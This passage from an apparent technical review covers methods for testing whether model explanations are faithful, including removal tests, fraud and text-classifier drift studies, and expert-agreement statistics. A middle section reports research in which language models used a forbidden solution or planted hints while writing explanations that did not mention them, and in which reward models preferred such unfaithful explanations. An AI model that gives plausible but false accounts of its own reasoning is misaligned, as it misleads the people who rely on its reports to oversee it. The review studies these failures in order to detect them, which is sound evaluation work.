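ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, retrains the model, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Retraining gets the model used to missing features, but the shape of the gaps can reveal the class. If an explanation method always ranks the centre highest in cat pictures and the edges highest in dog pictures, the retrained model can tell cats from dogs by where the blanks are. ROAR also needs a new model for each explanation method being compared.

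Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, propose a method that avoids both problems.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input. No explanation guides the removal, so the gaps carry no information about the class.
2. For each test input, take the $s$ elements (pixels, words or time steps) that the explanation ranks highest.
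3. Remove a random sample of those elements. The intended fraction is $\alpha$, but a cap applies: with $N$ elements in the input, the fraction is $\min(\alpha, \beta N / s)$. The copy therefore never faces more gaps than it met in fine-tuning.
4. Measure how far the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over many random samples. A faithful explanation should produce a large fall.
5. Do the same with the elements outside the top $s$, where a faithful explanation should produce a small fall.

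Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and the explanation selects 400 of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the test would remove 200 patches. But if fine-tuning never removed more than 100, the cap lowers $\alpha$ to 0.25.

To test whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew, so they took good ones and replaced growing shares of them with noise. Removing the top-ranked elements should reduce accuracy less as the noise grows, so the ideal correlation between the noise and the fall in accuracy is −1. For explanations by GradCAM, a heatmap method, on a standard set of small photographs, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, while plain removal scored +0.81 and ROAR +0.99, which is almost exactly the wrong order. A version with random partial removal but no fine-tuning scored +0.20, so fine-tuning improved the ranking. With a different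 heatmap method on the same photographs, F-Fidelity scored −1.00 and plain removal −0.68.

On short film reviews, however, plain removal also scored −1.00. The out-of-distribution problem is real, but its size depends on the data and the model. These experiments covered images, time series and text, but not tables of patient readings.

F-Fidelity scores a fine-tuned copy of the model. Fine-tuning is itself a model update, so the copy could rely on its inputs differently from the model on the ward. The hospital would need to make a new copy after every update, and it should also run plain removal on the deployed model. Realistic replacement values help with plain removal. The median site code, 0, at least describes a real building, but a record that mixes medians with real readings can still be unlikely.

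### Directed Prediction Change

A more practical weakness of infidelity is that it relies on random perturbations. Its value varies from run to run, so a small difference between two model versions may be sampling noise. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) propose a deterministic test.

They start from a stepwise removal test called Prediction Change. It replaces features one after another with baseline values and records the change in score at each step:

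$$\text{PC}_t = s(x_t) - s(x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the input after $t$ replacements. The tester goes through the features twice, from most to least important and then in reverse. With a good explanation, the score falls early on the first pass and late on the second. The area between the two curves, with extra weight on the early steps, gives the final result.

The removal test suits attributions that compare an input with a baseline, as SHAP does, but it misjudges local attributions such as gradients, which measure how the output would change if a feature rose slightly. Suppose the sepsis model adds 8 points of risk per unit of lactate, and a patient's lactate is 1 when the average is 1.5. The local attribution for lactate is correctly positive. But replacing her reading with the average raises her lactate, so her risk goes up by 4 points, and the removal test treats that rise as evidence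 against the explanation.

Directed Prediction Change corrects for this with two signs:

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(a_i) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(d_i) \cdot \text{PC}_t$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of the feature replaced at step $t$, and $d_i$ is the direction in which the replacement moved it. For this patient all three terms are positive, and so is the product. For a patient whose lactate falls from 2 to 1.5, the movement and the change in risk are both negative, and the product is positive again. A positive value means that the score moved as the attribution predicted. (The paper orients the individual steps the other way, with lower values better, but a higher final result still means a better explanation.)

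Iselborn and colleagues compared the tests on 4,744 explanations of models for skin-lesion images and home-equity loans. The gradient correctly describes a linear model's local behaviour, but it scored only slightly above random attributions on Prediction Change. On the directed version, it scored well above the other methods. For the images, the directed version needed 40 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 640 for a reliable infidelity score, and the median computing time fell by a factor of almost ten.

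It is less certain that the new directed test measures the same thing as infidelity. The two mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.71 in magnitude across the four models. On LIME explanations alone, they agreed strongly on two models, showed almost no relation on a third and disagreed on the fourth. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity, whose scores were bunched together and sometimes favoured poor settings. Their explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed without a known right answer. They also report that the directed test is less accurate on images, where each step changes many pixels at once and their directions can conflict. The out-of-distribution objection applies to the directed test too, because it replaces features with baseline values.

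For comparing model versions, its repeatability is a clear advantage. Run twice on the same model, explanations and patients, it gives the same number.

### Fraud detection across four time windows

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) applied a removal test to a fraud detector over time. The study put the card transactions in the IEEE-CIS dataset in chronological order, used the earliest 60% (354,324 transactions) as training data, and divided the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 transactions each.

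The detector was an Isolation Forest, a set of trees that split the data at random points. An unusual transaction ends up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. The explanation method ExIFFI follows a transaction through the trees and gives credit to the feature used at each split, with more credit for splits that cut away more of the data.

Ozechi first checked what kind of drift the data contained. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly from the training period. Two tests found no significant change in the relation between features and fraud. The drift therefore looks like covariate shift without detectable concept drift, although the share of fraudulent transactions also varied, from 3.1% to 4.3%.

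The fidelity test replaced the top five features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score:

$$\frac{|s(x') - s(x)|}{|s(x) + \epsilon|}$$

where $x'$ is the altered transaction and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A random-feature control showed that the explanations were picking out features that mattered. Replacing ExIFFI's top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. With 20 features the ratio was 12.2, because a larger random set is more likely to include something important.

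One forest, the static model, stayed fixed throughout. Ozechi trained four more forests, each on one window, and tested every forest on all four windows using that forest's own explanations.

| Forest | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Trained on window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
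| Trained on window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Trained on window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Trained on window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

The static model's fidelity score fell by 9.1%, but its feature rankings changed little over the same period. Rank correlations between adjacent windows stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. A team that tracked only stability, meaning how little explanations change, would have missed the drop in fidelity.

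The table gives some reason to doubt Ozechi's conclusion that explanation fidelity decays under drift. The forest trained on window 4 scored higher on window 1 than on its own training data, which distance from the training data cannot explain. Replacing five values may change the model's score less for later transactions. The explanations also became more spread out. For the static model, the top five features' share of importance fell from 18% to 17%, and the effective number of features in use rose from 206 to 222. When a decision depends on more features, replacing five of them changes the score less, even if the explanation is perfect. A raw score change cannot distinguish these possibilities from a real loss of accuracy in the explanations.

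Ozechi warns that monitoring only detection performance can miss a loss of fidelity, but the study does not show such a case. The static model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so ordinary performance monitoring would have revealed the problem first.

Ozechi's test of stale explanations is more convincing. For each window, Ozechi retrained a forest on all the data up to that point, then replaced either the five features ranked highest by the new forest's own explanation or the five ranked highest by the static model's explanation. Both replacements used the same forest and transactions, so most of the doubts above don't affect the comparison.

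| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of old explanation as a share of fresh | 75% | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Effect of old explanation as a multiple of random | 14.2 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 13.7 |

The old explanations were much better than random but consistently had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones, and the gap did not widen over the four windows. The fresh explanations' scores rose from about 0.036 in window 1 to 0.041 in window 4, so the decline in the first table did not occur in models that kept learning from all the data.

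These figures come from one dataset, one kind of detector, one explanation method and one way of replacing values. The updates were also mild. At least 60% of even the last forest's training data came from the original period, so it had much in common with the static model. In the sepsis illustration, where the update shifted the model's reliance from lactate to the site code, the stale explanation had only a third of the fresh one's effect (8 points against 24) and did worse than random.

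### Text classifiers on later data

An earlier study makes it even harder to generalise about decay. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained text classifiers on six datasets, including news topics, fact-checks and product reviews. They left each classifier unchanged and tested it on data from the training period and from two later periods. They scored eight attribution methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, then divided each score by the score for randomly chosen words, so a result of 1.0 means the method did no better than chance.

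They expected fidelity scores to fall whenever the classifier became less accurate, because a less accurate model should also be less confident. Accuracy fell steadily over time in three datasets, but sufficiency fell with it for only one attribution method on the news data and two on each of the two sets of Amazon reviews. The other methods showed no consistent pattern, and across the study fidelity rose or fell depending on the method. The best method multiplied the model's attention weights by their gradients, and on restaurant reviews it scored more than twice the random baseline in every period.

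Zhao and colleagues also came to distrust their sufficiency scores. If an explanation's words are sufficient, a second classifier that reads only those words should be able to reproduce the first one's predictions. They trained such classifiers on the top 20% of words chosen by each explanation method. With words from DeepLift, which had low sufficiency scores, the second classifier reached about 80% agreement with the first on later restaurant reviews. With words from a method that had higher sufficiency scores, it reached only 55%. The out-of-distribution problem may explain part of this conflict, because only the second classifier had been trained on fragments of text.

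Together with Ozechi's results, this means that accuracy is a poor stand-in for fidelity. Accuracy and fidelity may fall together, as they did for the static fraud detector, or diverge, as they did for many of the text explanations. A hospital therefore has to measure fidelity directly, and should report it as a ratio to a random control on the same cases.

### What to regenerate after an update

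Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to recheck. If a bank told an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, it can run the new model on the same application with that income and see whether the model still approves it.

An explanation of an earlier version of a model often does not describe the current one. *ReasonX* (2026) imitated retraining by splitting an income dataset in half and fitting a small decision tree to each half with the same settings. Some of the first tree's contrastive rules, which describe what would lead to the opposite answer, no longer fully held for the second. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) stored counterfactuals while a model went on learning from a stream of synthetic data. After 2,000 more examples, between 29% and 100% of the stored counterfactuals still worked for a logistic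 regression model, depending on the stream. Small, repeated corrections to the counterfactuals kept nearly all of them valid.

The counterfactuals in that experiment came from RobX, a method designed to withstand model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that at least 99.4% of RobX's counterfactuals stayed valid after each of eight kinds of single update, although they required larger changes from the person. The contrast suggests that counterfactuals that stay valid after one retraining may still fail after many small updates in succession. Other methods were more fragile. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals from a method built to handle small random changes to the model's weights stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the model was retrained on the same data from a new random start. A claim that an explanation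 is robust therefore has to specify the kind of update, and the hospital should rerun every stored counterfactual regardless.

Ozechi recommends regenerating other explanations after every update wherever people need an accurate account of the current model, and accepts old ones as a secondary diagnostic in the meantime. The evidence supports this rule, because even a mild update reduced the old explanations' effect by about a quarter, and nobody can tell from an old explanation alone whether the update was mild. For the illustrative hospital, the work would look like this.

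| | After a model update | After a shift in patients, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions for current patients | Regenerate | Keep, but retest fidelity on recent patients |
| Explanations of past alerts | Keep, labelled with the version that raised the alert | Keep |
| Surrogates | Refit and score against the new model | Score on recent patients and refit if the match has fallen |
| Counterfactuals | Rerun and replace those that fail | Keep, since the model's answer is the same |
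| Fidelity scores and random controls | Recompute on the same patients as before | Recompute on recent patients |
| Fine-tuned copy for F-Fidelity | Make a new one | Keep |

Past alerts are an exception. Version 1 raised the January alert, so the January explanation is still the right one to show a doctor who reviews that case in June. The hospital therefore needs to archive old explanations with their version numbers, and to keep the old model if it wants to retest them.

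## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A removal test needs an explanation that ranks or scores the input features, but a language model's explanation of its own answer is ordinary output text with no scores. Software calculates SHAP scores by running the model on altered inputs, so the scores depend on the model's behaviour. A written reason has no comparable link to the answer it accompanies, so it can be false even when all the software works.

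Suppose the example hospital also tries out a language model through a supplier's interface. The model reads a patient's record, answers yes or no on whether to raise a sepsis alert, and writes a note for the nurse, such as "Alert, because lactate is high."

### Training can reward a convincing explanation

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback teaches language models to sound convincing, and so favours plausibility over fidelity. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested one way this can happen. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a human judge. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot check whether the explanation matches the process that produced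 the answer.

Ferreira and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, algebra problems, each with a "math book" that contained its solution, and told the model not to use the book's solutions. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the book contained an unrelated solution, but the share of explanations that acknowledged the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

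These prompts combined a useful cue with a ban on using it, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred unfaithful responses 63% to 71% of the time. The preference remained strong for some hints that came without a ban.

### Predicting the answer to a changed input

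An explanation that describes how a model reaches its answers should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as follows.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a similar case that differs in one or two details.
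3. A predictor sees the original case, the model's answer and the changed case. It predicts the model's answer to the changed case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The tester runs the model on the changed case and scores both predictions.

The predictor is usually another language model, but it can be a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both.

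For example, suppose the hospital's language model raises an alert for a patient with high lactate and a fast heart rate, and its note mentions only lactate. The changed case is a similar patient with a fast heart rate but normal lactate. The predictor's forecast without the note is another alert, because of the heart rate, but with the note it predicts no alert. The note has helped if the model raises no alert, and has misled the predictor if the model raises one.

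Over many pairs, the score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictor is right on 70% of the hospital's pairs without the notes and 79% with them, accuracy rises by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 0.30. A negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse.

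Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For the medical and financial data, they used pairs of real records, which avoids the impossible patients that removal tests can create. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average, but roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

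An explanation can produce a gain without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The experimenters replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 models, NSG was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from models that had no access to how the original reached its answer. Across five model families, a model's own explanations added only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points over the replacements. Any sensible account of heart disease probably helps, because capable models tend to rely on the same facts. The hospital could use another model's notes as a control, just as it uses random features when it tests attributions.

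Yes-or-no answers also make this test easier to run than longer text would. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it to news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but left much room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge, since an explanation of one suggestion does not necessarily reveal what else the model has learned about medicine.

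### Changing a factor and looking for a mention

In an input-edit test, the tester adds a chosen factor to the input, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the new explanation mentions the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the tester changes the sentence to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

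For each edit, the test records whether the answer changed (influence, $I$) and whether the explanation cites the edit (mention, $M$), coding each as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over the whole dataset.

Suppose the hospital adds "admitted at the smaller site" to 200 records, and this changes the answer on 100 of them.

| | Note mentions the site | Note omits the site |
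|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 (faithful) | 40 (hides a factor that mattered) |
| Answer stayed the same | 20 (cites a factor that made no difference) | 80 (faithful) |

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \frac{60 \times 80 - 40 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 80 \times 120}} \approx 0.41$$

Some earlier tests used only the top row, so a model could get full marks by mentioning the site in every note. Phi-CCT gives no credit for that.

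The test can penalise an explanation for accurately mentioning the site. If a patient's lactate was already enough for an alert, adding the site could make the model more confident without changing its answer. The test can also miss paraphrases, because Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word. Mayne and colleagues also note that single-word edits cannot test how factors combine, and that newer models increasingly resist the planted hints that many such tests rely on.

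Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use software to search a model's responses for surprising behaviour, instead of planting hints. The software then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the code `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns numbers from 2 to 11, and gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An explanation that attributed the error to the parameter names would therefore have been right, at least about this change.

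### Attributions in words against self-written reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used simulatability to compare attributions with explanations that models wrote of their own answers. Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, saw the answer one of these models gave to one question in a pair and predicted that model's answer to the other, first without an explanation of the answer it had seen and then with one.

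The self-written explanations were either chain-of-thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, or post-hoc justifications written after it. For the attributions, software found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer and inserted it into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution as fluent prose.

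The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that the judge predicted exactly. The last two columns come from a check on the Llama explanations with DeepSeek-R1 as a second judge. Agreement is the share of cases in which both judges made the same prediction after seeing the explanation.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, second judge | Exact agreement of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
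| Chain-of-thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +17.9 | 52.74% |
| Post-hoc | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +1.6 | 35.22% |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +3.9 | 28.57% |
| Top sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 | +3.9 | 35.88% |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 31.89% |
| Attribution rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.6 | 14.20% |

Both judges favoured chain-of-thought, and fluent rewriting gained little with either. But the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 when the judge changed. A hospital that switched judges between two model versions could mistake a drop like this for a loss of fidelity. Even for chain-of-thought, the judges made the same prediction only about half the time. Exact agreement is a strict standard for free text, but the judges also disagreed in 23% of cases about whether the model would give any answer.

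The large gains from chain-of-thought do not show that it is correspondingly faithful. The judge's prompts contained the questions, the model's answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quoted the passage could supply facts the judge needed for the other question. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the Llama score by 4.5 points. Llama's reasoning also raised the judge's score by an average of 18.2 points when the judge predicted the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model. The part that comes from information about the model is better evidence of fidelity.

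### Fidelity before and after training

Results differ on whether further training makes explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues tested copies of the open Olmo 3 models saved at different stages of training. NSG stayed flat or fell in the early stages, when the models were learning from general text. It then mostly rose during post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, although one round of training on ordinary instructions lowered it. The largest reasoning model scored highest, at 34.3%, after extended reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check. These results cover only one model family.

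Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 3B on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut the model's reasoning short at each point, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. If the difference is small throughout, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. This measure of causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. They also measured how often a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, and this fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

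On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better, so the reasoning probably contributed little to the answers. Training on a small set of good examples before the reinforcement learning helped, and so did adding the two measures to the reward, which matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that fidelity generally fell during reinforcement learning in models that handle images and text, though it relied on another language model to judge fidelity. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into a model's response and examines how the model continues. It classes silent corrections, in which the model abandons the flawed reasoning without mentioning the change, as unfaithful. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually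 Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites RFEval's finding that reinforcement-style training can reduce fidelity while accuracy holds.

The rise in Olmo 3 and the falls elsewhere are compatible, because the studies tested different models and different claims. An explanation written to justify a settled answer can still help a reader predict the next answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one fidelity test and then applied others in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Among four tests that tamper with the reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. A supplier who says an update improved fidelity therefore has to name the test, as with attributions.

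Training a language model only for accuracy does not reliably make its self-explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on correct task answers often raised fidelity scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. Training on explanations built around the model's own predictions raised the scores in most settings.

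Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an edit that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. When the edits were randomly inserted words, Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. They report higher scores for hints about what a user believes, but those are harder to interpret because they give identical figures for a different training method. They made a single record, before training, of which edits changed the answer, so parts of it could become wrong as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may reflect answers drifting towards the old record.

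A model trained on out-of-date labels could write a new explanation that describes its predecessor, so regenerating explanations does not solve this problem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3 8B to describe how its answer would change if someone removed a cue from the prompt, using labels from the model as it was before training. The training also changed the model's behaviour, so some labels were no longer correct. When the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original answers, the explanations matched the current model in 79%, 82% and 63% of the cases where the old and new behaviour differed, on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations described the old model better. The tasks were narrow, with one cue each, but the results show that even an explanation written after an update needs a fidelity test.

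### Testing a model through an interface

The hospital cannot inspect its supplier's model, but this may matter less than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none made its predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone. The hospital can use an interface to run tests that need only inputs and outputs, provided it can distinguish changes in the model from changes in the test.

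**Recorded versions.** A supplier's model name may refer to whichever version is newest, so the hospital should request a specific version where it can, and record the version, date and settings with every answer. It should do the same for the judge. The supplier may also withdraw an old version, so the hospital should keep the full text of the answers and notes, including the answers to changed records. A new judge can then score the old version's notes, because once the model has answered, a simulatability test needs only this text.

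The cases, prompt wording, output format, and order of answer and explanation should stay the same from version to version, for both the model and the judge. In Hong and Roth's comparison, Llama's explanations were worth 24.0 points when it reasoned before answering and 3.2 when it explained afterwards. A small change to the hospital's prompt could therefore be mistaken for a large change in the model.

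**Repeated sampling.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce an alert on one run and none on the next. Suppose the hospital's model raises an alert on 60% of runs, whether or not the record mentions the smaller site. If the hospital ran each version of the record once, the results would differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), and it would wrongly conclude that the site mattered. With 30 runs on each, the difference between the two alert rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs and counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They left out the cases in between.

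Randomness also limits how well anyone can predict the model. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. An update that makes the hospital's model less consistent may lower its NSG even though the notes are no worse, so the hospital should re-estimate this limit for each version.

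## Expert judgement as a standard of comparison

Measuring whether explanations agree with expert judgement requires a reference from the experts. In practice, several busy people produce this reference by answering a particular question about particular patients, and a different question or panel can produce a different reference. Getting a reference looked easy in the sepsis example because the committee was unanimous.

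### Five ways to record a judgement

The most direct method is to have experts mark the relevant evidence in each case. A doctor ticks the readings that should drive an alert, or outlines the relevant part of an X-ray. Marks show what is relevant in one case, but not how much it matters or in which direction. They also depend on how selective the marker is. One doctor may tick only lactate while another ticks every abnormal reading, even if they agree about the patient.

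Experts can also rank features by importance. In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, three physicians scored the importance of each clinical feature on a five-point scale. The researchers sorted the features by average score and compared the list with the model's SHAP ranking. Averages can hide disagreement, since scores of 5, 5 and 2 give the same average as three scores of 4. The two rankings may also measure different kinds of importance. An overall SHAP ranking averages over patients, so a rare but decisive finding can rank near the bottom even though a doctor would put it near the top.

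Rating is quicker because the expert reads a finished explanation and scores it. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with averages from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper treats this result as preliminary because the panel was so small. Two raters who see the same quality may also give different scores because they interpret the steps of the scale differently. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe this problem for image quality in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

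Experts can choose the better of two explanations instead of rating each one on a scale. Researchers should randomise which explanation comes first and decide whether to allow ties. The judgement is only relative, however, so the better explanation may still be poor.

Experts can also write general criteria, which can then be applied to any number of patients. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from SOFA, an established score for organ failure. For example, a platelet count below 150,000 per microlitre scores one point out of four for severity. Yeo and colleagues used software to check whether explanations gave the most weight to readings that SOFA classes as severe. They call this a necessary but insufficient test of plausibility, because SOFA scores each organ separately and does not account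 for how problems interact. General criteria also leave out the exceptions that experts would make for individual patients.

### Whether experts have already seen the model's answer

Experts can mark, rank and write criteria before they see any output from the model. To rate explanations or choose between them, they have to read them first, and this may suggest an answer they would not have reached alone. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), which introduced a faster way to estimate SHAP values, reports that an emergency physician reviewed the features its methods ranked highest for predicting death in hospital and found them plausible. This kind of review cannot show whether the physician would have named the same features unprompted or would have accepted any reasonable list.

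The illustrative hospital could ask each doctor to mark the patient's record before seeing the model's prediction, lock the answer, then show the explanation and ask again. The locked answer belongs in the reference. The second answer is also worth keeping, because the difference between the two shows how much the explanation changed the doctor's judgement. A change is not necessarily a bias, since the doctor may have initially missed a reading that the explanation included.

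### Agreement beyond chance

Before using a panel's judgements as a standard, the hospital needs to know whether the panel's members agree with one another. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they give the same answer, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people sort the same cases into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

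Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person gave each answer at their own overall rate but assigned the answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two of the hospital's doctors review 100 alerts and decide for each whether heart rate should have been a reason.

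| | Second doctor: yes | Second doctor: no |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First doctor: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 alerts, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each answers yes 70% of the time, so by chance they would both answer yes on 49% of alerts and both answer no on 9%, which gives $p_e = 0.58$. Kappa is $(0.80 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.52$.

Now suppose they both answer yes on 78 alerts and both answer no on 2, with the same 20 disagreements. They still agree on 80%, but chance agreement rises to 79% and kappa falls to 0.05. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas from different studies are comparable only in broad terms, because the value depends heavily on how common each answer is. Gwet's AC1, an alternative they describe, is less sensitive to this imbalance.

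Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. If $n$ raters judge each of $N$ cases, and $n_{ij}$ of them put case $i$ in category $j$, then

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

$\bar{P}$ is the share of rater pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases, and $p_j$ is the share of all answers that fall in category $j$. If three out of four doctors give the same answer, three of the six pairs agree, so the share for that case is 0.5.

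Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, disagreement can be the squared difference between two scores, so scores of 4 and 5 count as less disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Alpha can also be used when ratings are missing. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated rating panels and found that alpha stayed accurate even when half the ratings were missing at random, while Fleiss' kappa became badly biased. With complete data on unordered categories, alpha and Fleiss' kappa gave almost identical results.

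### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the level of agreement that experts reach with one another on the same question and the same cases. Without it, nobody can interpret a model's score. If the hospital's doctors agree with one another at a kappa of 0.52, an explanation that agrees with one of them at 0.50 does about as well as a colleague would. If the doctors agree at 0.90, the same 0.50 is a poor result. (The choice of scoring formula is a separate matter, but the ceiling and the model's score have to use the same one.)

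A panel's majority view is usually steadier than any one member's, so an explanation can match the majority more closely than two members match each other. For a fair comparison, a hospital can leave out one doctor at a time from the panel and measure how closely that doctor matches the majority of the rest. It can then score the explanation against the same majorities.

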